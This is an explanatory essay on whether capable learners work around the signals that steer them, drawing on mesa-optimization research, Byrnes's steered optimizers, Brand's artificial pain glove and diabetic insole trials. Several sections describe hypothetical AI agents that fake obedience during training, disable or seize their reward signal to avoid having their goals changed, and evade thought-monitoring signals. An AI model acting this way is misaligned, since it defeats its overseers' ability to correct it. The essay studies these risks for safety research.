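# Would a capable learner work around the internal signals built to steer it?

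## What a steering signal is and how a learner can get around one

A steering signal is an internal signal, fixed in advance by evolution or a designer, that shapes what a learning system does or comes to want. Examples in people include pain, hunger, fear and guilt. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning where a program improves by trial and error, the usual steering signal is reward, a number that code computes as the program acts. The number is higher when things go as the designer intended. In both cases, a simple, rigid mechanism serves to keep a powerful, flexible one on course. Neuroscientists, philosophers and AI safety researchers have all asked, in different terms, what happens when the flexible part has its own goals and understands how the rigid part works.

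A cook who picks up an iron pan straight from the oven lets go before having time to think, which is an unlearned reflex. The pain that follows has a slower effect, because the cook learns from it. A week later the cook reaches for a cloth first, and even the thought of grabbing an oven-hot handle has become unpleasant. Evolution supplied the pain and a brain that can learn, within one lifetime, what causes it, but no gene contains anything about iron pans. The part of a system that learns from experience in this way, models the world and plans is called the learner.

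In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), part of a series on brain-like AI, Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, roughly divides the human brain into a learner and a part that steers it. He assigns more than nine-tenths of the brain by volume to the learner, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. These regions produce useless output at birth and become useful through experience. The steering signals come from the remainder, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which run on hardwired rules and have no direct access to ideas such as debt. A goal like getting out of debt therefore has to develop in the learner, under the influence of drives that contain no concept of money.

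An essay in the magazine *Asterisk* admires this theory but describes it as far from validated in its details. It cites as support a 2023 finding by Fei Chen and colleagues that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if specific instructions evolved in those regions while the cortex stayed generic. But the finding is only suggestive, because those regions also control breathing, temperature and much else that might need specialised cells.

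The cook learns over a lifetime, but some learning takes only minutes. A language model whose parameters no longer change can still learn a task, or facts about its own situation, from the text it is given (its context). A system can learn about the signals that act on it in either way.

### Two pictures of a learner with its own goals

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) wrote the best-known account of how a trained system could end up with goals nobody gave it, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possibilities for those that score well on an objective it represents inside itself. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. Training a neural network is also a search, over the network's parameters, and they call the training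 process the base optimizer. If the resulting network runs its own search, for instance over plans, it is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below"), or more plainly a learned optimizer.

A learned optimizer's objective is whatever happened to produce good results in training. Suppose an agent gets reward for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. It may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which from its behaviour until it enters a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment problem" for the task of closing the gap between the objective used in training and the one the system learned.

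Once training ends, the network's output no longer depends on the training objective, so a learner can only work around the signal during training. The 2019 paper's example is an agent on a small grid that wants to reach corner B, while training favours corner A. The agent will face two training episodes and then three in which nobody modifies it. If it heads for B at once, training rewrites its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes and then to B, it reaches B three times. An agent that knew all this and cared about every episode would pretend to obey during training. The agent is hypothetical, and the paper deliberately offers no trained system that behaves this way.

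Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, describes a different arrangement. In a steered optimizer, programmers write the learning and planning algorithm themselves and let it run, perhaps only once, with no resets. A separate fixed system monitors it throughout and sends it rewards or other signals. The programmers can't write a goal about paperclips directly into the code, because a system that builds its concepts from scratch has no concept of a paperclip when it starts. They have to steer it as it runs. Byrnes thinks the human brain works this way. For example, someone who tries a new food and finds it delicious immediately has a new goal, and may go to a different shop and rearrange an evening to get more of it.

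This second picture better fits the question of whether a learner will respect its signals, because the learner keeps receiving the signal as it grows more capable. The signal can also change the learner's goals later, so a learner that already has goals has a reason to care about it. People provide many examples of this second picture. Byrnes regards humans as an instance of both pictures, with evolution searching over brain designs and the hardwired parts of each brain steering the learner within it.

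Steered optimizers fit the human case better, but they are further from present AI. In 2020 Byrnes could not name a working one offhand, and the *Asterisk* essay points out that developers do not train language models this way. Findings about people therefore apply most directly to a kind of machine that engineers may or may not build.

### Override, avoidance, disabling and capture

A learner can obey a signal or *override* it, which means acting against the signal and accepting the penalty. For example, a cook who lifts a hot pan and sees a toddler underfoot may hold on all the way to the counter, even though the pain is as strong as usual and still creates the urge to let go.

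*Avoidance* means arranging one's circumstances so that a signal does not fire against one's present aims. Byrnes gives the example of a person who declines to try a drug for fear of addiction. Suppose, he writes, that an alien built the human brain to make people take this drug, and so included a mechanism that detects the drug and installs a desire for more. A person who understands the mechanism can avoid its effect by never taking a dose, since merely thinking about the drug installs no desire. Byrnes classes most "productivity hacks" as avoidance too, because they are ways of managing one's own future signals.

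*Disabling* means removing or weakening the signal. The cook would do this by rubbing anaesthetic cream into their fingers before a shift, and the wearers of the surgeon Paul Brand's artificial pain system did it by switching the system off. *Capture* means producing a rewarding signal directly, without getting what the signal was meant to secure. Saccharin is a mild case because it tastes sweet, as sugar does, but provides no energy. AI researchers usually call capture *wireheading*, after the idea of running a current through a wire in the brain's reward circuits.

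Avoidance, disabling and capture all count as circumvention. Override does not, because it leaves the signal in force. The cook's hand still hurts, and the pain will also affect the next decision. The boundary is not always clear, because avoidance defeats a signal's purpose only when the learner can escape the signal without protecting what it is meant to protect. An oven glove, for example, prevents pain by preventing burns, which is what pain is for.

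### Why a learner might circumvent its signals

The argument that a capable learner would do so rests on five premises.

1. The learner has goals that differ from what the signal favours.
2. It represents the signal as one more thing in the world, with causes and effects.
3. The goals and the signal conflict in situations the learner faces.
4. A way around the signal is within reach, at a price worth paying.
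5. Nothing in the learner wants the signal kept.

If all five premises hold, circumvention follows from ordinary planning and doesn't require a rebellious temperament. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), Byrnes compares it to packing a lunch because the cafeteria may be closed. An AI that plans well and wants something its programmers do not would likewise see the chance that they will switch it off or edit it as an obstacle. Each case below tests one or more of the premises. A learner that leaves its signals alone is as informative as one that works around them, because we can then ask which premise failed.

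The best supported of the five claims is that a learner's goals diverge from the signals used to steer it. A history of rewards is always compatible with many goals. Byrnes gives the example of "don't lie" and "don't get caught lying". A designer who punishes only the lies that are discovered can't tell which of the two a learner has acquired. Hubinger and colleagues add that some goals take less computation to pursue than others. Evolution favoured reproduction, but a child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of having children twenty years later. Simply disliking stubbed toes takes far less computation. Learners in complicated environments should therefore tend to acquire convenient proxies for what the designer wanted, and these proxies fail when circumstances change.

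Knowing about the signal is different from being shaped by it. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a learner that internalises the training objective, so that its own goal changes to match, from one that only models the objective as a fact about its surroundings. A learner can pick up the information it needs for such a model during ordinary work. An agent that forecasts technology share prices needs data about current AI, and may learn from the same data how developers train systems like itself. People likewise learned about evolution long after it had shaped them, and few responded by trying to have as many descendants as possible.

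A learner's goal can conflict with its steering signal for a long time before the conflict affects its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose goal is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner. The robot cleans well as long as the floor is the easiest source of dust, but then it discovers an easier one, the soil in a potted plant. Its earlier good behaviour was no evidence that its goal matched the signal, because until then both had favoured cleaning the floor.

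Whether a learner can get around its signals also depends on when it tries. In the comments on Byrnes's 2020 essay, a reader called Pongo suggested that a misaligned steered optimizer would have a reason to escape its signals quickly, and so might make clumsy attempts while it was still too weak to succeed. Byrnes thought this possible but would not rely on it. A system may need a long time to work out what the signals are, and by then it may be skilled enough to plan around them.

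The fifth premise is where people and simple models of rational agents differ most. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), Byrnes starts from the observation that the main effect of wanting something is to make one more likely to get it. A planner that wants to cure cancer will therefore want to keep that desire, and it has no separate basis for welcoming a signal that might change it. People do seem to have such a basis, since they can want sweets but wish they didn't, or dislike homework but wish they liked it.

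Byrnes explains people's attitudes towards their own motives by proposing "Approval Reward", a hypothetical component of the brain's reward system that responds to what friends and idols would think of a person's conduct and even of their desires. Nobody has yet worked out in detail how it works, but one can doubt that the circuit exists and still accept that people have these attitudes. A person endorses a signal or desire when, on reflection, they want to go on being moved by it. A related formal idea, reflective stability, concerns which goals an agent would keep if it could rewrite itself.

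The same person can let a signal revise one goal but tamper with the signal to protect another. Byrnes says the thought of someday no longer enjoying chocolate isn't troubling, but would vow today to respond differently if making the world a better place ever stopped feeling fulfilling. In that case, Byrnes would alter their own brain until it felt fulfilling again.

A learner might also keep a signal because it is useful, but this reason is weaker than it looks, since the learner could get the same information in another form. Pain is useful to cooks because without it they would burn the hands they need for work. A small light that came on at sixty degrees would give them the same warning without hurting, and would be much easier to ignore.

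### Prize or value

In the five premises, the signal is an obstacle to the learner. Two rival predictions from the same set-up are that the learner will see the signal as something to obtain or as part of its own values.

A learner that wants the signal itself is expected to try to seize control of it. Byrnes gives a logical reason to take this seriously in *The technical alignment problem*: the value "I like it when reward arrives" fits every possible history of rewards, so no amount of training can rule it out. If the learner came to predict reward perfectly, it would rate a plan to hack the source of reward very highly. But if its predictions never become perfect, its values will not match the signal, and the designers wanted to close that gap. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends the prediction to AIs that want high reward only for their current action, and to AIs that want above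 all to be the system their developers select for deployment, even if that means giving up reward.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that this misunderstands what reward does. When someone eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led there. Those thoughts were mostly about friends, the shop around the corner and being hungry, and few were about reward. Similarly, if a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in the bin, the robot's rubbish-related habits grow stronger. When the robot later learns about the button, it can foresee that pressing it would turn it into a machine that presses buttons, and that less rubbish would then reach the bin. It has come to care about getting rubbish into the bin, so it leaves the button alone. Turner adds that the theorems showing that reinforcement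 learners converge to maximum reward assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive. For example, an agent that met their conditions would cross the world to try cocaine if cocaine were rewarding enough.

The argument has limits, some of which Turner states. A later note confines it to one family of algorithms, in which the system adjusts its behaviour directly and does not plan with a model of the world. According to a forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objects that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner also grants that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. A fellow researcher Turner quotes, Quintin Pope, remarks that a robot that ignores the button as a prize would probably still seize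 it to stop anyone from using it to change its values. If Turner is right about prizes, designers have less reason to fear that a learner will capture the signal for its reward, but as much reason as before to fear that it will disable the signal.

Pongo, the commenter on Byrnes's essay, gave a first-person version of the other prediction. An imagined pleasure, such as eating an endless cake in an endless forest, might sound wonderful, but Pongo always allowed that it might feel empty in practice, and would treat that feeling as a discovery about what was worth having. Byrnes asked whether Pongo would eat the cake if it contained tiny robots that replaced the feeling of emptiness with deep fulfilment, and Pongo said no. This is only one person's introspection, but the test is useful. A learner that wants the feeling of fulfilment as a reward should eat the cake, and so should one that wants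 the cake itself and sees the feeling of emptiness as an obstacle. Only a learner that treats the signal's evaluation as part of what it values has a reason to refuse.

### A toy calculation

A hypothetical example shows how the loss from disabling a steering signal affects a learner's decision. Suppose an act brings the learner a gain *g* and draws a penalty *c* from the signal, and the learner will have *n* chances to perform it. Disabling the signal brings a one-time loss *k*. All amounts are in units of what the learner itself cares about. If the learner complies and never performs the act, it gets 0. If it performs the act every time despite the penalty, it gets *n*(*g* − *c*). If it first disables the signal and then performs the act every time, it gets *ng* − *k*.

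Disabling beats complying when *k* is less than *ng* and beats overriding when *k* is less than *nc*, so it is the best of the three when *k* is less than both. The table uses *g* = 3, *c* = 5 and *k* = 12. Its last row adds a penalty of 20 on the plan to disable.

| | *n* = 3 | *n* = 10 | *n* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Override | −6 | −20 | −40 |
| Disable | −3 | 18 | 48 |
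| Disable, with a penalty of 20 on the plan | −23 | −2 | 28 |

The learner does best to comply if it has three chances ahead and to disable the signal if it has ten, even though its goals, the signal and the cost of disabling are the same in both cases. If we swap the gain and the penalty, so that *g* = 5 and *c* = 3, disabling is still best only with more than four repetitions, but a learner with three chances now does best to override the signal, and comes out 6 ahead. So we would expect a learner that wants something badly but seldom to override the signal occasionally, and a learner that meets the same penalty every day to disable it. If the learner would also lose something by going without the signal, as the cook would, that loss is counted as part of *k*.

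The calculation leaves out the fact that a steering signal can change *g*. After enough burns, the cook no longer wants to touch the pan. If a signal changes the learner's goals early enough, the learner may never have a reason to remove it.

Disabling the signal lets the learner avoid every future penalty *c* on the act, but not a penalty on the plan, which applies while the learner is still making it. With ten chances, a plan penalty of 20 is enough to make compliance the best option again. With eleven, it is not enough, because disabling yields 1. Any fixed penalty on the plan only raises the number of chances at which disabling becomes the best option, and a learner with a long enough future will have that many.

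Such a penalty also requires a signal that responds to what the learner is thinking, as some signals in the brain appear to do. Byrnes calls rewards that depend only on outward behaviour and its results "behaviorist", and notes that almost every reward function in the reinforcement learning literature is of this kind. A signal that responds to thoughts has to detect plans to disable it. If it detects one such plan in four, the expected penalty in the example drops from 20 to 5, and with ten chances disabling is worth 13. A learner that knows which plans trigger the signal can do better still by reaching the same end through plans that don't.

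## The artificial pain system that its wearers switched off

Around 1970, the surgeon Paul Brand gave people who felt no pain an electronic substitute for it, much like the cook's warning light. Brand worked at a leprosy hospital in Carville, Louisiana. Leprosy, like diabetes, can destroy the nerves that carry pain, and he had found that his patients lost fingers and feet largely because nothing stopped them from injuring themselves. According to his memoir, *The Gift Nobody Wants*, the National Institutes of Health had received applications from scientists who wanted to reduce or abolish pain, but his was the first to propose creating it. He argued that spending a million dollars on warning such patients could save the government many millions in treatment and amputations, and the institutes agreed to fund the project.

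### Sounds, lights and shocks

Brand's team wanted to copy the nervous system on a very small scale, with sensors at the fingertips and the soles of the feet, wires to carry the signal and a device to alert the wearer. Engineers at Louisiana State University made the sensors, metal disks smaller than a shirt button whose electrical resistance changed under pressure. One engineer joked that healthy people would soon want the system too, because it would warn them of danger without hurting.

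The team struggled to decide when a sensor should fire. The threshold had to separate gripping a fork from gripping broken glass, and allow for the extra jolt of stepping off a kerb. The team also knew from their own research that the worst damage came from ordinary stresses repeated thousands of times, as in walking. Living tissue copes with this by changing its threshold. An infected finger becomes about ten times more sensitive, so the person stops using it. The metal disks could not adapt, and after many compromises the team settled for fixed limits of pressure and temperature.

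The sensors also wore out after a few hundred uses, and short circuits set off false alarms. Each sensor cost about $450, and a long walk around the hospital grounds could ruin a $2,000 sock. Before long the patients worried more about protecting the sensors than about protecting themselves.

The team first tried a device like a hearing aid that hummed under normal pressure, buzzed at slight danger and made a piercing noise when the danger was real. A patient who was turning a screwdriver too hard would hear the noise, assume that the glove was wrong again and carry on. Blinking lights worked no better. An engineering professor on the project, whom Brand calls Tims, argued that the team would never protect the patients' limbs unless the signal hurt. One of his graduate students then built a coil that gave a painful but harmless electric shock. The team taped it to the armpit, where patients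 could still feel pain because leprosy usually spares the warmer parts of the body.

Some volunteers dropped out at this point. Charles, one of the most conscientious, stayed, and Brand watched him try to loosen a rusted bolt on a motorcycle engine while wearing the glove. Charles put some force behind the wrench and jerked back when the shock came. He studied the engine for a moment, reached under his armpit and disconnected a wire. Then he forced the bolt loose and reconnected the wire. Brand writes that he knew then that the project had failed. He gave it up after spending five years and more than a million dollars on it.

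The patients with the screwdriver overrode a signal they could ignore without penalty. The shock hurt Charles, so he disabled it. The coil penalised him for pressure on the glove but not for reaching for the wire, so his *k*, the one-time loss from disabling in the toy calculation, was close to zero. Charles then reconnected the system, and he seems to have wanted it on in general and off for one bolt. A steering signal can therefore fail even when its wearer broadly endorses it.

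### What the failure supports

Brand writes that "any system that allowed our patients freedom of choice was doomed." He concluded that pain has to be unpleasant, because people who only know about a danger do not stop what they are doing. It also has to last as long as the danger does, and people must not be able to switch it off.

Brand also noticed that patients resented the shocks as punishment for breaking rules, rather than seeing them as warnings that a hand was in danger. He blames this on the shocks having no link to the patient's sense of self, since they were felt in the armpit when the danger was to the hand. In his view, a person who has never felt pain attends to the task, while a person with normal pain attends to their own safety.

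This is a memoir by a man who had come to thank God for pain, and it gives no count of how often wearers obeyed or ignored the signal. A bigger problem is that the project had several other reasons to fail, and false alarms alone might have been enough. Suppose someone makes 1,000 movements with the glove on, 5 of which would do harm, and the sensors catch all 5 but also fire on 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The wearer then gets about 55 alarms, 50 of them false. These figures are invented, since Brand gives no error rate, but ignoring an alarm that was wrong ten times out of eleven would not be obviously foolish. Making the alarm painful would make it harder to ignore but no more accurate.

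The wearers also had little chance to discover that an alarm had been right, because they could not feel the injury and damage from repeated small stresses may not show until much later. Brand's project is good evidence that an unreliable signal that the wearer can disconnect will not restrain someone intent on a job. It does not show whether a reliable signal that didn't hurt would have worked.

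### Why pain might have to hurt

Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* gives a general reason to expect Brand's result and cites the Carville project as evidence. It argues that many systems learn at two levels. A company's managers steer by quick internal measures, such as the number of daily users, which can mislead them for years. Bankruptcy is a far cruder signal, because a single outcome reflects millions of decisions, but nobody inside the company can redefine it.

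DeepMind used the same arrangement to train agents to play capture-the-flag in teams. Each agent learned from points it earned during play, which came often but were only loosely related to winning. A slower process judged the agents by their match results, so it would eventually replace an agent that collected points but lost matches. The replacements were altered copies of stronger agents, and the alterations included how much they valued different kinds of points.

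In Gwern's account, the painfulness of pain corrects a person's bad plans much as bankruptcy corrects a company's. Human planning is fast and clever but often wrong, and death or disability would correct it too late. Pain counts against every plan that

 involves it, and the planner cannot reduce its weight to zero. Gwern cites Ezequiel Morsella, who imagined a nervous system that made running across hot desert sand feel good whenever running was the best way to reach water. Such a creature would have no inner conflict, but if there turned out to be no water, it might go on enjoying the run while its feet burned. A person's feet would hurt whether or not the plan was right, which would give the person a reason to reconsider it.

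This argument is compatible with people overriding pain for an expected benefit. They put up with vaccinations, and some have sawn off a trapped hand to save their lives. If the benefit never arrives, the continuing pain eventually changes their minds. But the argument rules out letting people switch pain off, because humans plan too poorly and have too much to learn within one lifetime to be trusted with that ability. A learner that had better information about its own body and made fewer mistakes would therefore lose less by going without pain.

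Pain is only an estimate of bodily damage, though, and it can be badly wrong, as it is in many people with chronic pain. A person's beliefs can also change it. Brand describes how Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist, studied 215 casualties from the Anzio beachhead in the Second World War. Only one in four of the seriously wounded soldiers asked for morphine, while about 80 per cent of the surgical patients Beecher had seen in private practice begged for it or for similar drugs. Beecher thought this was because soldiers saw their wounds as an escape from battle, while civilians saw theirs as a calamity. Pain is therefore less independent of the rest of the mind than Gwern's comparison with bankruptcy suggests. But the soldiers hadn't decided to feel less pain, and Gwern thinks the danger lies in deliberate control.

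The response to pain also depends partly on early experience. Ronald Melzack raised Scottish terrier puppies in padded cages that kept them from the usual knocks and scrapes. The dogs later poked their noses into a flame repeatedly and showed no distress when it burned them. Their normally raised littermates fled after one encounter.

### People whose pain is missing, brief or blocked

People born without the ability to feel pain have to rely on planning to avoid injury. Brand learned about one, a student named Jane, on a visit to McGill University. Her neurologist said she was usually very careful, but she once tried to lift her car out of a ditch. She heard a crack and drove straight to the hospital, where X-rays showed a broken back. Her condition affected sweating, and after a few weeks she became so hot in her plaster cast that she tore it off with her bare hands. The bone healed badly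 and later severed her spinal cord. She died at twenty of a urinary infection whose warning pains she could not feel.

Jane's life fits Gwern's argument, since she knew about her condition and still destroyed the cast protecting her. But she lacked the information that pain provides as well as its unpleasantness. A reliable gauge might have detected the infection without hurting her.

Some conditions separate the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness. As Gwern notes, the philosopher Daniel Dennett reported in 1978 that people who take morphine after a pain has started often say that it is as intense as ever but that they no longer mind it. Pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, has a similar but more lasting effect. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* recounts the original case from 1928, a patient who could tell sharp from dull all over her body but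 did not recognise anything unpleasant in a painful stimulus, and who injured herself. Berthier and colleagues described six more patients in 1988 who did not pull away from painful stimuli and, according to *Pain suffering and the self*, seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. If that is right, the sensation alone does not teach people what to avoid, which is what Gwern would predict.

The evidence on asymbolia is thin, however. Doctors have reported only about 30 cases. Berthier's six patients also failed to react to threatening gestures, and five of them to verbal threats, so they may have lost a response to danger in general. Many researchers attributed the condition to damage in the insula, a region deep inside the cortex. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* objects that the six patients' injuries often spread beyond the insula and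 that nobody had replicated the finding. The patient it describes had lost much of the insula on both sides and still found pain distressing. This is evidence against the theory that painfulness arises in the insula, but it doesn't show that the earlier patients responded to pain normally.

*Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* links the distress of pain to how the brain represents bodily damage as affecting the self and its prospects. On this view, people with asymbolia feel the damage but don't feel that it is happening to them. Brand said something similar about his patients and the shocks. If both are right, a painful signal can also fail to protect a hand because the person does not treat the signal as about their own body.

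Milder conditions suggest the harm comes in degrees. Gwern describes the Marsilis, a family with an inherited mutation, who feel pain only briefly. They have broken bones and scars but have avoided the worst injuries of people who feel no pain. This fits Brand's view that pain has to last, although the mutation also dulls the sensation. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with different mutations, regularly burns and cuts herself during housework, and put off treatment for a damaged hip and then an arthritic hand until it was almost too late. She has still had a son and taken in foster children. These cases are few, and researchers noticed them because they were unusual, so nobody can say how much pain a careful adult needs.

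None of these people chose to lose their sense of pain. The basketball player Bob Gross felt pain normally until his team asked him to start a game on a badly injured ankle and the team doctor injected a strong painkiller in three places. During the game, people across the arena heard a bone snap. Gross ran up and down the court twice more before he collapsed, and the injury ended his career early. He had a lifetime's experience of pain and good reason to protect his ankle, but neither made up for the missing pain signal.

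His case also weakens the contrast Brand draws between artificial and natural pain, because people can switch off natural pain too once they have an anaesthetic. Some of Brand's own arthritis patients took such large doses of steroids to relieve their pain that their bones lost calcium. Brand thought that most of them would destroy their hands within days or weeks if they had a wire like Charles's. If his guess is right, ordinary pain protects people partly because it has been hard to turn off.

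### Warnings that do not hurt

More recent trials have tested modern devices similar to Brand's sock on people whose diabetes has numbed their feet. Pressure on a numb foot can cause an ulcer, which may lead to amputation. The device in the best-known trial is a thin insole with eight pressure sensors, linked to a smartwatch. It alerts the wearer if pressure at a sensor is above 35 millimetres of mercury, about the level at which blood stops reaching the tissue, for at least 95 per cent of a 15-minute period. The watch vibrates, sounds an alarm and marks the place in red on a picture of the foot. The wearer should then walk around for two minutes. If the alert persists, they should sit down and take the weight off the foot, then check whether the shoe is tight or has something inside it.

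Abbott, Chatwin and colleagues (2019), in *Innovative intelligent insole system reduces diabetic foot ulcer recurrence at plantar sites*, followed patients for up to 18 months. All had already had an ulcer and all wore the insoles, but only some got alerts. The trial recruited 90 people and compared 58 of them.

| | Alerts | No alerts |
|---|---|---|
| New ulcers | 4 | 10 |
| Days of follow-up, added across patients | 11,835 | 8,638 |
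| Ulcers per person per year | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Patients with at least one new ulcer | 4 of 32 | 6 of 26 |

The rate of new ulcers was 71 per cent lower with alerts, but the trial was so small that the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 91 per cent. The ten ulcers in the control group occurred in only six people, and the difference in how many patients developed an ulcer could easily be due to chance. Orpyx, which makes the insole, paid for part of the research. The trial provides encouraging but inconclusive evidence that a painless warning can prevent injuries.

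Chatwin, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *An intelligent insole system with personalised digital feedback reduces foot pressures*, looked for the mechanism in 46 of the same patients. For about 16 weeks the two groups had similar numbers of high-pressure spells. After that, patients who received alerts had fewer, apparently because they had learned which activities set off the watch and changed position before it alerted them. Pain had the same slower effect on the cook, who learned to reach for a cloth, but here it happened without pain. However, the total time under high pressure did not fall significantly, so the explanation is tentative.

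Patients could have stopped the alerts by leaving the insoles off. Those who received alerts wore the insoles for about 6.0 hours a day and those who didn't for about 6.8, a difference that could be due to chance. The alerts did not clearly make patients wear the insoles less, but Chatwin and colleagues had already excluded eight patients who wore them very little. Both groups went without monitoring for most of the day.

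People who wear the device may still not act on its alerts. In *Podiatrist-Delivered Health Coaching to Facilitate the Use of a Smart Insole* (Macdonald, Perrin and colleagues, 2021), ten volunteers in Australia wore the same model for 12.5 hours a day over four weeks, after podiatrists had coached them in its use. They received about 23 alerts a day and failed to relieve the pressure within three minutes for 71 per cent of them. Some alerts came while people were driving or cooking. Others came while they were sitting down, and several wearers did not understand how a resting foot could be under high pressure. The insole measured sustained pressure, so the alerts may well have been correct, but they seemed random and people stopped trusting them. Participants who had previously had ulcers believed the alerts, but felt unable to do much about the shape of their feet.

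The trials are compatible if a warning can work without being obeyed every time. A patient who ignores most alerts may still learn over several months to stop tucking a foot under the chair. The insole is also easier to obey than Brand's glove was, because obeying it usually means getting up or shifting position, while Charles would have had to leave the bolt where it was. Charles wanted to save his hands, just as the insole wearers want to save their feet, but people may put the task at hand ahead of a general aim when stopping would leave the task unfinished.

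Some patients say they would welcome help with such moments. Corser, Yoldi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Smart Sensing Sock to Prevent Diabetic Foot Ulcers*, interviewed 20 people with numb feet and two carers about a proposed sock that would detect rubbing. One said that they got distracted on busy days on their feet, and that with an alarm they would know when to take a break. People who already had glucose monitors were used to reacting to alerts. Others expected to stop trusting the sock if it beeped every five minutes and they found nothing wrong. About a third of the group underestimated their risk of another ulcer. The participants were responding to a description of the sock, so the interviews are better evidence of what people want from a warning than of what they would do about one.

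Two further trials should narrow the uncertainty. ISRCTN's registry entry *Could smart insoles help monitor and improve diabetic foot health?* (2023) describes a British study of 90 people, due to finish in February 2026, that measures whether they respond better when they have a choice of devices and help with acting on alerts. Vascular News' *WIREDUP trial set to test patient-facing app for diabetic foot ulcer prevention* describes an American trial that aims to enrol 400 patients and record how long they go without a new ulcer. Nurses will review the data every week and contact patients who are having trouble, so a good result would not show that the alerts work on their own.

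Doctors who treat existing ulcers have often taken away the patient's choice to remove the device, as Brand thought necessary. *Global Research Trends and Healthcare Innovations in Plantar Pressure Management* reports that casts patients cannot remove heal ulcers better than removable devices, mainly because patients keep them on. *Utilization of a Smart Sock for the Remote Monitoring of Patients* cites a study in which patients used a removable cast walker only 28 per cent of the time. Patients used the paper's own sock, which only tracked temperature, 22 to 25 days a month. *Preventing foot ulceration in diabetes* reviews a trial of protective footwear in which 77 of 171 patients wore the shoes as asked, and only those patients showed a benefit.

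A cast is a physical restraint, however, and protects the foot whether or not any signal reaches the patient. *Sensor-Assisted Wound Therapy in Plantar Diabetic Foot Ulcer Treatment* (Hochlenert, Bogoclu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that put pressure sensors inside casts and dressings that patients could not remove. It randomly assigned 20 people to treatment with or without alerts from the sensors. Ulcers healed in a median of 40.5 days with alerts and 266 without, though both groups walked about the same number of steps. The trial was tiny, and the alerts also went to staff, who may have done much of the responding. But it suggests that painless alerts can still help when the patient cannot remove the protection. Patients who agree to such a cast decide once, in the clinic, and cannot easily reverse the decision when something more urgent comes up at home.

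## People who act against their own fear, hunger and guilt

Charles could stop Brand's artificial pain by disconnecting a wire. People have no comparable way to switch off fear, hunger or guilt, and understanding these feelings does not remove them. A nervous flyer may know that the drive to the airport was more dangerous than the flight and still be afraid at take-off. But people can act despite fear or hunger. Nervous flyers board planes, and others fast, confess or walk into burning houses. How far reflection frees people from a feeling depends on how they respond to it.

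### What people can do about an emotion

Psychologists use the term emotion regulation for the ways people influence their own emotions. The best-known scheme, by James Gross, sorts these by the stage at which they act on an emotion. The earliest stage is choosing the situation. *Distraction and Expressive Suppression Strategies* gives the example of a student who works in the library to get away from a roommate's boring jokes. People who can't choose their situation may be able to change it, as a frightened speaker does by moving the podium. They can also direct their attention elsewhere, or think about the situation differently, which psychologists call reappraisal. Once the emotion is under way, they can still try to suppress it.

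Choosing or changing a situation is avoidance. So is shifting attention, though it happens inside people's heads. Hiding an emotion is override, because a speaker who hides their fear still feels it and gives the talk anyway. Trying not to feel the emotion at all would count as disabling the signal, if it worked.

Reappraisal is harder to classify. A plane passenger who is frightened by a bang under the floor, then learns that it was only the wheels folding away, has corrected a mistaken fear. A smoker who dwells on a grandfather who smoked until ninety uses the same technique to quiet a justified fear. Reappraisal counts as avoidance when people choose an interpretation for its effect on the feeling and not because it is true. In many experiments, researchers ask participants to do this. *Unpacking reappraisal* (Denny, Jungles and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of reinterpretation, in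 which participants looked at disturbing pictures or clips and told themselves a story that made the scene seem less bad.

*Dealing with feeling* (Webb, Miles and Sheeran, 2012) pooled 306 experimental comparisons of these techniques. It expressed each effect as *d*, the difference between the averages of two conditions divided by the spread within them. A *d* of 0.36 means the average person who uses the technique does better than about 64 per cent of people who don't.

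| What participants tried to do | Route around the signal | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Take another perspective | Avoidance, unless the new view is more accurate | 0.45 |
| Reinterpret the event | Avoidance, unless the new view is more accurate | 0.36 |
| Hide the emotion | Override | 0.32 |
| Distract themselves | Avoidance | 0.27 |
| Suppress the feeling | Attempted disabling | −0.04 |
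| Suppress thoughts of the event | Attempted avoidance | −0.12 |

People can therefore weaken an emotion by changing what it responds to, but not by trying to stop it directly. Even the successful techniques leave most of the emotion in place. *Emotion Regulation*, a textbook chapter, breaks the same results down by what the experimenters measured. Techniques aimed at the response had a large effect on behaviour (0.90), no reliable effect on reported feelings, and a small effect on bodily reactions in the wrong direction (−0.19). We would expect this pattern from override, where people control what they do while the signal continues.

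Later work mostly agrees. Denny and colleagues found that both reinterpretation and taking a detached view reduced negative feelings, and *Applying a synergistic mindsets intervention to an esports context* cites a large recent study that put the effect of reappraisal on such feelings at 0.39. Suppression may work better than the older figures suggest. The two experiments in *Conceal and Don't Feel as Much?* (2024) compared each participant's feelings under different instructions and found that participants also felt less negative when they hid their emotions, so acting against a feeling may weaken it a little.

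But these averages come from mild emotions, usually produced by photographs. *Distraction and Expressive Suppression Strategies* notes that reappraisal appears not to work when an emotion is intense, which is when people would most want it to. Effects on the body are also inconsistent. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* pools 267 effects, and the largest average was 0.62, for the startle reflex in people who chose their own technique.

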